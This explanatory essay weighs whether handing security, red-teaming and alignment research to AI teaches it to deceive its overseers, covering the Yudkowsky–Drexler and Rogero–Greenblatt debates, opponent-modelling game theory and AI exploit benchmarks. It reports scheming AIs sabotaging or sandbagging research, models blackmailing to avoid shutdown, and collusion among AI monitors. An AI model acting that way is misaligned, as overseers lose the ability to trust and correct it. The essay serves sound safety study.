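# Adversarial reasoning in security, red-teaming and alignment research, and what automating that work teaches an AI

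## The worry, and the safety plans it concerns

Adversarial reasoning means working out how to make something fail, or what an opponent will do, and acting on the answer. Some fields of research consist of it. Vulnerability researchers look for security flaws in programs, and cryptanalysts look for ways to break ciphers and digital signatures. Red-teamers attack a system, now often an AI model, with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, also use adversarial reasoning when they study how an AI might deceive the people in charge of it and how those people would notice.

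AI companies have begun to give this research to AI systems and plan to give them much more. Critics object that an AI that works on attack and deception, or learns from that work, may pick up the skills to deceive its own overseers. They most fear scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. A schemer has to judge what its overseers believe, what they will check and how they will react, and act accordingly. This is an example of opponent modelling, which means choosing one's actions based on a picture of what another agent believes, wants and will do. Poker players and negotiators do this all the time, but someone attacking a cipher mostly does not, because a cipher has no beliefs.

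Whether an AI gains any lasting skill from such work depends on whether it is only being used or also being trained. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Using the model doesn't change the weights, so it carries nothing into the next session except what somebody has written down. In reinforcement learning, one form of training, a grader (a program or another model) scores the model's attempts at a task, and the training procedure changes the weights to make the higher-scoring ways of acting more likely.

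An experiment from August 2026 involved both operations. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 devise ways of retraining smaller models. The retraining changed the smaller models' weights, but the agents started each round afresh and knew about earlier rounds only from a memory file and a shared forum. An AI could do adversarial work this way for months and be no more skilled at the end, unless someone used the record of that work in later training.

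### Plans that hand safety work to AI

In 2022 Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed a "minimal viable product for alignment", an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. Humans might never find a full solution unaided, he reasoned, and the field already had more ideas than people to pursue them. He also found it much easier to judge an alignment idea than to think of one, so a model could propose a hundred or a million ideas and people could keep the best. The system would not need to be smarter than the best human experts or have access to the open internet. The main drawback, Leike admitted, is that such a system is close to one that speeds up AI progress in general.

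OpenAI soon turned the idea into a programme. AXRP's podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever with four years to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. The company now has the broader goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, one that can set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI saw strong progress towards this goal. Many safety experts fear this kind of automation, though some people hope it will produce a breakthrough in alignment.

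The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given the fullest defence of delegation. His argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) starts from the concern that AI labour may massively accelerate the development of more capable AI, and that safety will fall behind if it still depends on slow, scarce human labour. In a companion essay, he describes a "sweet spot", a period of development in which AIs can already do a great deal for safety but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions around them. One strategy is to stay in that period as long as possible and do as much safety work as possible.

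Carlsmith thinks research that experiments or formal proofs can check should come first. The automated researchers that do it can then improve the methods for checking conceptual research, which people have had to judge mostly by argument. He thinks the plan could fail because people can't judge the results, because scheming AIs sabotage research or hold back their best efforts, or because there is too little time, data or money. He finds the option of getting alignment research out of actively scheming AIs frightening, and considers it temporary at most.

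Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published plans with a step of this kind. In February, Anthropic (2026) issued the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In an accompanying Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic set itself public goals in security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. According to a news summary, *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, those goals include automated red-teaming that goes beyond the company's earlier bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). Two months later, in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic directly addressed the delegation question of whether language models could help to align themselves.

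AI already does some alignment research. Leike (2026), now at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude writes almost all of the research code. It can mostly run standard procedures alone, such as evaluations and fine-tuning on examples, and it does most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep these tools. Claude also does automated auditing, in which an auditor model places the model under test in a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown or a job as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get it to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript.

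Another safety plan is to have AI agents repair known faults in models. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safeguards). For each failure, the agents' best method improved on the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced researchers also supplied ideas, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic plans to study the approach on production-grade models.

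Chen and colleagues chose these tasks because public benchmarks can measure success, human time is the bottleneck, and the work seemed comparatively safe to automate. For the last point they rely on Bowkis, Marie_DB and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that the danger lies in tasks where people cannot reliably catch the AI's errors. Leike similarly looks for areas where progress is measurable when judging what is ready to automate. One of his examples is control, meaning safeguards that should hold even against a misaligned AI, where automated red-teaming measures progress.

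Automating measurable work first bears on the critics' worry because attacks are easy to score. The target either misbehaves or it does not, so much adversarial work would be automated well before the conceptual questions that people find hard to grade.

### Yudkowsky's argument

The sharpest form of the objection comes from a 2022 exchange between Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Drexler is an engineer who laid out the idea of molecular nanotechnology in his books *Engines of Creation* and *Nanosystems*. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless something drastic changes.

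*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) restates a proposal from Drexler's earlier essay "Applying superintelligence without collusion". It argues that people need not trust any single AI if they divide the work among many. Some systems propose plans, others compete to find faults in them, humans choose, and further systems carry out the plans and monitor the results. Deceiving the humans would then require collusion, which designers can make difficult. Collusion gets harder with more systems, greater differences in their training and objectives, more limited communication, and fewer repeated interactions. It is also harder when a single defector can expose the plot.

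Yudkowsky first replied that twenty entities much smarter than their makers, all of which stood to gain by cooperating, would find a way to cooperate. Drexler answered that anyone dismissing a promising approach should provide something like a theorem. Yudkowsky conceded that there would be no formal proof and that weaker systems might well fail to cooperate. He then asked how these weaker systems would stop someone else's stronger AI from destroying the world six months later. Drexler replied that they could excel at bounded tasks in engineering design, strategic planning and contests between attacking and defending teams, and that defenders could use the results to build physical and technical defences before any attacker was ready.

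Yudkowsky responded to that answer that he would rather build one AI that tries to accept correction and thinks only about nanotechnology and a single use of it drastic enough to prevent the catastrophe. It would not think about AI design, its programmers or any other minds. Drexler's systems, set to spy on one another and detect deception, would be "thinking about other minds and thinking adversarially and thinking about deception", which Yudkowsky considered more dangerous even if they never colluded. He wanted an AI that starts with no ready-made knowledge of these subjects, and an alarm that would sound if it began to reason its way to them. The whole line of research would then have to stop, because if only that train of thought were cut off, another would eventually escape detection. He called his own option "still doomed" and claimed only that it was safer than Drexler's.

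In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Yudkowsky extended the point to alignment research as a whole. He said an AI doing this research must understand AI design, human psychology, game theory, computer security and the ways AI could go wrong. He contrasted this with research on raising human intelligence, which would need only biology, though he thought a very capable AI would be dangerous there too.

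Yudkowsky did not lay the argument out in steps. It needs at least these four:

1. Much safety work, including red-teaming and the study of deception, requires adversarial reasoning, and in particular reasoning about other minds.
2. Doing that work, or learning to do it, builds the skill.
3. The skill transfers to the AI's own overseers, so that practice at catching or beating other AIs helps it to deceive the people watching it.
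4. There is other work of equal value for safety that does not call on this skill.

Some adversarial jobs require more reasoning about minds than others, so premise 1, that the work requires such reasoning, is examined separately in the sections on kinds of opponent, on vulnerability research and cryptanalysis, on red-teaming and on alignment research about deception. "How the work becomes training, and what the training rewards" examines whether the work builds the skill (premise 2), and "Whether attack training carries over to other settings" examines whether the skill transfers (premise 3). "Choosing what to hand over and how to set up the work" covers whether safer work of equal value exists (premise 4), along with proposals to build AI that does not model minds at all. "What the evidence supports" assesses the four premises together.

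Premise 2 covers two mechanisms, and Yudkowsky's comment has a safeguard for each. The first restricts training, so that the AI starts off without knowledge of minds and deception. The second, the alarm, restricts use, because a capable model might work out how to deceive in the middle of a job even if its training left that out. The four premises all concern the ability to deceive, but the argument also assumes a motive, without which that ability would do no harm.

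### Replies, and what each side grants

Commenters in the same thread questioned premise 4. One asked how Yudkowsky could be confident that the nanotechnology he had in mind was physically possible, and added that the technologies for such a decisive act might be impossible to design without thinking about minds. Another said that such an engineering programme would take many intermediate steps and a lot of labour, probably robotic. Yudkowsky replied that biology already runs on molecular machines and that known physics allows much stronger ones, but he didn't address the question about minds. A research programme that has to manage laboratories, suppliers and staff may well involve some modelling of people, though probably far less than a programme for catching liars.

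In an appendix, Carlsmith accepts much of this worry. He agrees that, other things equal, alignment research involves a wider and more dangerous range of topics than narrow science does, and that this counts in favour of plans built on narrow science. But he objects that such plans generally require holding back AI development to a very significant degree, and that most of them end in enhanced human researchers, who are slower than AIs and cannot be copied. His other reply concerns premise 2. Developers train frontier models on internet text, so the models have already been exposed to psychology, game theory, computer security and the alignment debate itself. Keeping them ignorant of these topics would mean abandoning the standard way of building them. Carlsmith therefore considers only the marginal risk of further engagement, which he judges worth taking.

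That is a judgement, and he offers no measurements to support it. It is a strong argument against hoping for an AI that has never heard of deception, but a weaker answer to the narrower worry about practice, since reading about bluffing is less preparation than playing ten thousand scored hands.

Drexler fully accepts premise 1. For the best security red-teaming, he would have superintelligent-level systems search for military strategies "for achieving destruction and power" inside closed simulators, while competing systems look for ways to thwart them. He disputes the conclusion, arguing that an arrangement can be safe even if one component is very good at deceiving, if differently built components are positioned to expose it. He grants that this argument shows only that some arrangements resist collusion, not whether a given one does. He also calls further progress in alignment "extraordinarily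 important", partly because it makes AI more useful.

Drexler expects sensible engineering to produce the required diversity mostly by itself. Current practice gives some reason to doubt this. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the agents that proposed methods and the monitor that vetted their code all ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the agents shared a forum and a leaderboard over many rounds. Nothing suggests that they colluded, and a separate evaluator and hidden test data gave further protection. Still, Drexler lists similar actors, open communication and repeated interaction among the conditions that make collusion easier.

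In October 2025, Joe Rogero, a critic of the delegation plans, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who defends a version of them, debated the question of motive. Greenblatt had imagined AIs that outperform top human experts in AI development, safety research and philosophy, and that are aligned well enough for people to defer to them. Rogero replied that such AIs would come to understand their own motives. Any set of instructions contains conflicts and trade-offs that an AI has to resolve. He argued that an AI good at understanding and reconciling competing drives in general would probably understand its own, since it would be spending years of subjective time on that subject. It would then discover that its aims differ from its makers' aims. He considered an AI "smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to successfully rebel" an unstable combination at best, and he expected the leading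 companies to race past it if it existed.

Rogero's argument adds a route to harm that the four premises leave out. The premises cover only the skill that the work sharpens, but he argues that the work also leads the AI to examine what it wants, which might give it a motive to cause harm.

Greenblatt claimed only that people could get much useful labour out of AIs too weak to rebel, not that such AIs could automate safety work completely. He agreed that alignment which survives an AI's reflection on itself is probably hard to achieve, and he did not think the default course of events was safe. But he disputed the assumption that the AI's goals would be misaligned in the first place. He thought it reasonably likely that AIs at this level would not scheme even once they understood their own motives and options, and he thought dedicated effort could make this more likely. By "aligned" he meant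 that an AI robustly pursues the intended aims while doing safety research, a much weaker condition than sharing human values completely.

Rogero acknowledged that Greenblatt's example was a thought experiment, not a proposal, that the two agreed on quite a lot, and that the required kind of mind might be possible in theory. But he did not accept that partial alignment makes a powerful system much safer. He said that if developers knew how to build a powerful AI without misaligned goals, they would not need it to solve alignment. Greenblatt answered that a system just capable enough to take over the research may be far easier to align than a wildly superhuman one.

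Evidence from actual models gives Greenblatt some support, at modest levels of capability. Leike reports that Anthropic's models scored markedly better on automated alignment audits in November 2025 than in May, and that fairly simple additions to training reduced one kind of harmful conduct, which includes blackmail to avoid a shutdown, to essentially zero. He says this was alignment "on easy mode", when people could still read and understand what the models produced. He adds that it would be pretty easy to turn Claude into a malicious model that is just as smart and just as able to act on its own.

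## How to tell what kind of opponent a research task involves

In his 2022 exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky named thinking about other minds, thinking adversarially and thinking about deception in one breath. A research task can call for one of these without the others. Someone trying to crash a program thinks adversarially all day and may never need to consider what anyone believes. A negotiator considers it constantly and may never tell a lie. So premise 1, that safety work requires adversarial reasoning and in particular reasoning about other minds, needs checking one task at a time. Four questions do most of the sorting:

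1. Is the target fixed or responsive?
2. Must the worker predict a particular mind, or only cover the worst case?
3. Does success require that someone believe something false?
4. Does the opponent resemble the AI's own overseers or graders?

The questions apply to individual tasks because one job can include several tasks with different answers. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its own network, may spend the morning studying a program and the afternoon talking a receptionist into revealing a password.

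### What each question asks

A responsive target, such as a person, a defender or an AI model, reacts to what the attacker does, while a fixed target, such as a program or a cipher, does not.

Responsive targets differ in how much they learn. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys the methods artificial agents use to predict what other agents will do, want or believe, and compares them partly by whether the other agent can change its behaviour. A simple agent may choose each action from its latest observation alone. An adaptive one learns from the past and may build a model of the agent that is modelling it. A deployed AI model with fixed weights and no memory between conversations is closer to the simple agent, because it reacts within a conversation but the next attacker faces the same model. A security team that notices an intrusion will change its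 defences. Even a program is no longer a fixed target if its maintainers are watching and can repair it during the attack.

Question 2 is the hardest to answer, because people often model a mind when they don't have to. Knowing how people choose passwords helps in guessing them, and a bug hunter may look where a tired programmer probably cut corners. The answer depends on whether the task could succeed without such guesses about people.

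For question 3, a tactic counts only if it relies on the victim believing something false, so keeping a secret is not enough. A burglar who picks a night at random only leaves the guard uncertain, but one in a courier's uniform needs the guard to believe he is a courier. Covering one's tracks also counts, because it works by convincing the victim that nothing happened.

Question 4 matters because of premise 3, that skill gained against other opponents transfers to the AI's own overseers. Those overseers are people and models that read the AI's reports, its code and often its written reasoning, and then decide whether to accept the work. An opponent resembles them if it sees similar evidence and judges it by similar standards. A monitor that reads another AI's code for signs of sabotage resembles them closely, while a poker player, who sees cards and bets, resembles them only slightly. Question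 4 is about the opponent within the task. Developers who use a task for reinforcement learning also need a grader, even when the task is to break a cipher, and "How the work becomes training, and what the training rewards" covers that complication.

### Worst-case reasoning and opponent modelling

A small game shows what separates the two halves of question 2. An attacker chooses between route A, worth 3, and route B, worth 1. A defender can watch only one route, and an attack on a watched route gains nothing. Both choose without seeing the other's choice. The attacker's gains are:

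| | Defender watches A | Defender watches B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 3 |
| Attack B | 1 | 0 |

Write u(a, d) for the attacker's gain from attack a against defence d. A defender who reasons from the worst case solves

min over d of [ max over a of u(a, d) ].

The defender finds the most damaging attack against each defence, then picks the defence for which that damage is smallest. If the defender had to commit to one route, watching A would risk a loss of 1 and watching B would risk a loss of 3, so the defender would watch A.

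The defender can do better by randomising. Suppose the defender watches A with probability q. An attack on A then gains 3(1 − q) on average, and an attack on B gains q. These are equal when q is three quarters, and either attack then gains 0.75 on average. Watching A less often would raise the average gain from attacking A above 0.75, and watching it more often would do the same for B.

The attacker can do the same calculation. If the attacker chooses A with probability p and B otherwise, the average gain is 1 − p when the defender watches A and 3p when the defender watches B. These are equal when p is one quarter, so an attacker who chooses A a quarter of the time averages 0.75 whatever the defender does. This equals the limit the defender can impose on the attacker's average gain. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two values always match in finite two-player games where one side's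 gain is the other's loss and both may randomise.

These calculations use only the table of gains, so their results are the same whether the guard is expert or inattentive, and the attacker doesn't need to model how the guard thinks. Albrecht and Stone note, however, that minimax, the standard algorithm for worst-case play in games such as chess, is a special case of modelling an opponent, in which the opponent is assumed to value every position at exactly the negative of one's own valuation. Someone who reasons from the worst case therefore makes the same assumption about every opponent, without learning anything about a particular one.

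Opponent modelling starts from a belief. Write b(d) for the probability the attacker gives to defence d. The attacker then chooses the attack that maximises

the sum over d of b(d) × u(a, d).

An attacker who believes the defender watches A 90 per cent of the time expects 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 from attacking A and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from attacking B, and so attacks B. If the belief is right, that beats the guaranteed 0.75, but if the defender watches B instead, the attacker gets 0. The average gain from always attacking B equals the fraction of the time that the defender watches A, so it beats the guarantee only when the defender watches A more than 75 per cent of the time.

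Now suppose the attacker can deceive the guard by making a noise on route A that is certain to draw the guard there. Attacking B then gains 1 instead of 0.75. The extra gain depends on the guard's false belief that the attack will come on A, so the answer to question 3 is yes. For attacking at random the answer is no, because it doesn't rely on a false belief, even though the guard knows just as little about the plan.

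Albrecht and Stone describe an intermediate method in which a player records how often the opponent has made each move, considers every strategy within a set distance of that record, and prepares for the worst of them. If the attacker has seen the defender watch A 90 per cent of the time and allows an error of 10 percentage points, the defender's true rate is at least 80 per cent, and attacking B gains at least 0.8 on average. With an allowance of 20 points, the rate could be as low as 70 per cent and the gain as low as 0.7, so the attacker does better to return to the quarter-and-three-quarters mixture, which guarantees 0.75 on average. An attacker who trusts the model less sets a larger allowance, which brings the play closer to worst-case reasoning.

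The approach that works best in practice depends on how predictable the opponent is. Seth Hamman's textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* describes an experiment in which one player hid money in one of four boxes in a row and another got a single guess. The second box had a different label from the rest. Game theory predicts that seekers will win 25 per cent of the time, but they won 33 per cent. People avoid the ends of a row and the box that stands out, so 45 per cent of hiders chose the third box. A seeker who knew this and always opened the third box would have won 45 per cent of the time.

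*Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a defender allocating guards against human attackers does better by modelling how they behave. A method called MATCH, which avoids modelling the attacker, had beaten the leading method that used a model. Nguyen and colleagues built a better model of how people subjectively value their options, and it significantly outperformed MATCH. Its advantage was smaller against security intelligence experts, who played more rationally than workers recruited online and so left fewer mistakes to exploit.

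A research task may therefore benefit from a model of a mind even if it doesn't require one. For such tasks, "no" is too crude an answer to question 2, so the table at the end of this section also allows "helps".

### Level-k reasoning

When you model an opponent who is also modelling you, the reasoning can go on indefinitely, as in "I believe that you believe that I believe." Game theorists use level-k reasoning to describe how far people take it. A level-0 player makes the obvious choice or picks at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on.

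*Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (2022) credits the idea to an experiment that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, which used a guessing game called the beauty contest.

In a common version, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. As the 2022 paper defines the model, every player above level 0 believes that the others reason exactly one level less deeply. Level-0 players choose at random and average 50, so a level-1 player picks about 33 and a level-2 player about 22. Deeper reasoning approaches 0, the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

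In the two-route game, the obvious defence is to watch A, the more valuable route. A level-1 attacker therefore attacks B, a level-2 defender watches B, and a level-3 attacker goes back to A. This cycle never ends, so an attacker who can't tell how deeply the defender reasons may prefer the guaranteed 0.75. Hamman's textbook reports that defenders tend to start at level 0, because they focus on what they are protecting, and attackers at level 1, because they instinctively consider the other side. The attacker who is 90 per cent sure that the guard is on A reasons much like a level-1 player, and loses to any defender who thinks one step further.

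People seldom reason many steps deep about what an opponent believes. Albrecht and Stone cite a model fitted to a large body of human play that put the average at 1.5 steps. At that average, 81 per cent of players take at most two steps, according to *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games* (2016). Extra depth may not help much anyway, since levels beyond the second brought no significant benefit in experiments with artificial agents playing repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiating. If that holds more widely, an AI that wanted to mislead its overseers would gain less from longer chains of "I believe that you believe" than from accurate knowledge of what those particular overseers check. That is a reason to give question 4 as much attention as question 2.

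Measuring the depth of a language model's reasoning is harder, because its training data probably includes decades of published results from the standard games, so it can give a level-2 answer from memory. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) addresses this with one new game and adapted versions of three standard ones, designed to tell levels apart up to a depth of 10, and tests four models on them. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) likewise distinguishes retrieving a level that suits a familiar category of game from computing one for the game at hand. Similarly, a yes on question 2 means that a research task calls for opponent modelling, but an AI may still complete it using remembered patterns.

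### The security mindset

Security professionals call the habit of looking for ways to make things fail the "security mindset". In *The Security Mindset*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2008) contrasted it with ordinary engineering, which is about making things work. His examples come from daily life, and the answers to the four questions differ among them.

One of Schneier's examples is a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering live ants by post. He noticed that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address on the card. The weakness is in a fixed procedure, and finding it takes no insight into anyone at the company. Another example is a liquid containing a code unique to its owner, who paints it on valuables to prove that they are his. Schneier's idea was to paint it on somebody else's valuables and call the police, which works only if the police wrongly believe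 that the valuables are his. He also discusses a student's blog post about collecting a stranger's car from a dealership by giving the owner's surname. That scheme, too, works only if the staff are deceived.

All three show the security mindset, but only the last two involve deceiving anyone, so you can't tell from the label whether a job gives practice in deception. When a reader asked about the resemblance between the security mindset and the criminal mindset, Schneier called it "pretty deep and essential" and said the two differ in how people act on them. This fits Yudkowsky's distinction between ability and motive.

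In the dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Yudkowsky split Schneier's term in two. Ordinary paranoia means imagining what an adversary might try and blocking it. The deeper skill is to defend against mistakes in one's own assumptions. His main example is a file of passwords. An ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the file, or encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere. Someone with the deeper skill has the computer store only a scrambled version of each password, which it can compare with what a user types but which is hard to turn back into the password. An attacker who reads the file then doesn't get the passwords needed to log in, so the system's safety no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

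In the two-route game, ordinary paranoia means thinking hard about which route to watch. The deeper skill would be to block route A. The defender can then always watch the remaining route, and the attacker gets 0 however clever he is. This applies worst-case reasoning to the system's design, and it doesn't require knowing how the attacker thinks. Cryptographers build similar reasoning into their formal definitions of security, which the next section explains.

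Yudkowsky also explains in his dialogue why such care is necessary even when no opponent comes to mind. Suppose a program accepts one-kilobyte inputs, of which there are about 10^2,400, and 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent adversary who understands the program might. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to optimisation, meaning any process that selects for particular outcomes, and treats the presence of an enemy as less important.

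He applied this to AI that improves itself. Its designers should have the system measure its own progress, so that they don't have to guess how fast it will improve, and suspend itself if that progress passes a set limit, until a programmer has checked it. They should also have it use only methods that people have approved in advance, so that safety does not depend on someone reaching a stop button in time.

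Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue complicates his later argument. An AI that helped people remove assumptions from a design would do some of the most valuable security work without modelling any particular mind. But in the dialogue he also called thinking in terms of adversaries mandatory, so he did not claim that the deeper skill of removing assumptions could replace it.

### Does security resemble machine learning?

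Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher far more optimistic than Yudkowsky, argued in 2023 that security is a poor guide to machine learning. One reason he gave is that machine learning is unlike other fields, and trained networks tolerate rearrangements that would wreck a rocket or a cryptographic protocol. His more important point is that work on giving AIs good values usually has no opponent. Attackers adapt to a security measure that stops 99 per cent of new attacks, and it soon stops almost none. But if a training method produces an AI with good values 99 per cent of the time, the training process does not adapt to defeat it, so Pope considered such a method very close to a full solution.

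Suppose a timer replaces the guard in the example, switching a camera between the routes and leaving it on each for half the time. An attacker who knows this, but not where the camera is at a given moment, should always attack A and will gain 1.5 on average. An attacker who plans for the worst case still averages 0.75. This attacker loses half the possible gain by treating an indifferent process as an enemy, and Pope thinks alignment researchers make the same kind of mistake.

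He grants that users of a deployed model do search for inputs that make it misbehave, and that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary. But he argues that the possibility of such an AI doesn't make today's research adversarial, because the aim is to avoid creating one. He also points out that security researchers can usually tell when they have broken something, while alignment researchers disagree about what a given failure means.

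One reader accepted that training does not try to trick anybody, but replied that it does search a vast number of possible programs for one that scores well, so researchers have to reason about search. This is close to Yudkowsky's remark about optimisation. If the scoring has a flaw that chance would almost never expose, a search for high scores may still find it. Training is therefore more dangerous than the timer, though unlike an attacker it does not aim to cause harm. Pope himself wrote that a misaligned AI, once it existed, would be "thinking back" and would call for the security mindset, and the reader agreed.

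Pope and his critic agree on more than their argument suggests, and question 1 shows where. Pope's objection is persuasive for research that compares training methods, where the target is mostly fixed, but it is much weaker when the model under study can notice the researcher and react.

### What security teachers mean by adversarial thinking

People who teach security have tried to define the skill more exactly, and their definitions differ along the same lines. Hamman and Hopkinson (2016) quote two earlier ones in *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity*. Melissa Dark and Jelena Mirkovic emphasise examining a system's rules and working out how to subvert them. Fred Schneider calls adversarial thinking the essence of game theory, with the added difficulty that in security the players don't have a complete list of possible moves. The first definition includes finding a flaw in a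 fixed program, while the second centres on another player.

Hamman and Hopkinson's own definition has three parts: technical ability, an unconventional way of looking at systems, and strategic reasoning. They took these from a psychological theory that divides intelligence into analytical, creative and practical components. Their example is an intruder whom the astronomer Clifford Stoll tracked in the 1980s. The intruder knew the Unix operating system well, noticed that a feature for sending mail could do something its developers had never intended, and altered logs so that administrators would not notice him. The first two concern a fixed target and require no model of a mind. The third requires some idea of what administrators look at, and it leaves them with a false belief.

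Of the three abilities, only strategic reasoning is opponent modelling, and Hamman and Hopkinson found that security courses mostly neglected it in favour of technology. The division is conceptual, and they did not measure whether the abilities vary independently among real attackers. Still, if students can graduate with strong technical skills and little training in anticipating people, the two are at least partly separable in humans.

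In a later experiment, *Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking in Cybersecurity Students*, Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues (2017) tested students before and after two hours of basic game theory and found a statistically significant improvement in how well the students anticipated other people's strategic actions. This also gives some support to premise 2, that practice builds the skill, in the case of people. It is not evidence about language models, which learn differently and have already been trained on game theory texts.

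### A scoring table for research jobs

The next three sections apply the four questions to particular jobs and supply the entries for the table below. The target is marked "fixed" or "responsive". Predicting a mind and false belief are each marked "no" if success does not depend on them, "helps" if they improve work that could succeed without them, and "yes" if the work cannot succeed without them. Resemblance to the AI's own overseers or graders is marked "no", "partly" or "closely". If a job combines several tasks, the entry should describe the most demanding one that the AI will do.

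| Research job | Fixed or responsive target? | Must predict a particular mind? | Needs a false belief? | Resembles overseers or graders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities in a program | | | | |
| Breaking into a defended network | | | | |
| Cryptanalysis | | | | |
| Red-teaming an AI model | | | | |
| Auditing an AI model for hidden aims | | | | |
| Designing tests for deception | | | | |

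## Vulnerability research and cryptanalysis

Vulnerability research and cryptanalysis both aim to break systems, but this doesn't always require reasoning about other minds. In security work, the need arises when an attack moves from the researcher's own machine to a network that somebody is guarding.

### The steps of vulnerability research

A vulnerability is a flaw that breaks a program's security, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw. Researchers usually start by listing everything the program accepts from outside, such as files, network messages and settings, because an attacker may control any of these. Code that no outside input reaches is of little interest.

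The researcher then asks what the programmer took for granted about each input. Suppose a photo viewer reads a picture's size from the start of the file, reserves that much memory and copies the picture in. The programmer assumed the stated size was correct. If a file understates the size, the viewer writes the rest of the picture into memory that holds something else. This flaw, called a buffer overflow, is one of the oldest kinds.

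The researcher then tests the code, either by writing an input by hand to violate one particular assumption or by running a fuzzer, a program that produces millions of malformed inputs and records which ones cause a crash. Purely random inputs would cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, as in Yudkowsky's one-kilobyte example, so most modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary those further. A long run can produce thousands of crashes from a handful of flaws. The researcher groups the crashes by cause, checks that each one can be reproduced, and drops those that no attacker could trigger.

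The last step is to judge whether an attacker could exploit what remains. Many crashes only stop the program. Others give the attacker a little control, perhaps over a few bytes of memory, and the exploit writer tries to extend it step by step until the program runs code of the attacker's choosing. Modern systems make this harder by, for instance, randomizing the layout of memory and confining risky code to a sandbox, a walled-off area from which it can't reach the rest of the machine.

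The programmer's thinking matters mainly at the second step. Good researchers have a sense of where programmers tend to make mistakes, such as in code written in a hurry or copied from a project with different rules. But the assumption is in the code regardless of what the programmer was thinking, and a fuzzer can violate it even if no one has noticed it. A wrong guess about the programmer wastes only one test. The programmer also doesn't respond to the researcher's attempts, since they wrote the code beforehand, often years earlier.

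### How far AI does each step

The best public measurements date from spring 2026, and most concern Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected partners because of its skill at this work. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, treats finding flaws and exploiting them separately, and the evidence for the two differs greatly in quality.

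Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to be informative, so it turned to public records. Across 21 notable organisations that used Mythos Preview, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above their 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Funding may explain some of the rise, since Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to search their own software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as good as elite human researchers but saw no entirely new classes of flaw.

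Epoch AI found a clearer improvement in sorting suspected flaws. Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and judged severity better. This seems to be partly because it can try to build an exploit for a suspected flaw, and a working exploit proves the flaw is real.

The evidence on exploits is much firmer. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports results for Anthropic's models on two new academic benchmarks. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 since-repaired flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and records how many of 16 successive capabilities it achieves with each. Every model could trigger the flaws. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards controlling memory inside the sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get out of it. Mythos Preview reached the top level, where the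 attacker can run any code in the V8 process, on 21 of the 41 flaws, and only one other model on the scoreboard reached that level, which it did twice.

ExploitGym is broader, with 898 repaired flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other software, a two-hour limit per task, and the usual defences switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks, against 15 for Opus 4.6. The benchmark's designers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws allow a full exploit, so 157 is roughly a quarter of what was possible. In another 69 tasks, Mythos Preview captured the secret string that marks success but used a different flaw, so those attempts did not count. Good attackers use whatever way in they find, which makes it hard to write a grader for their work (see "How the work becomes training, and what the training rewards").

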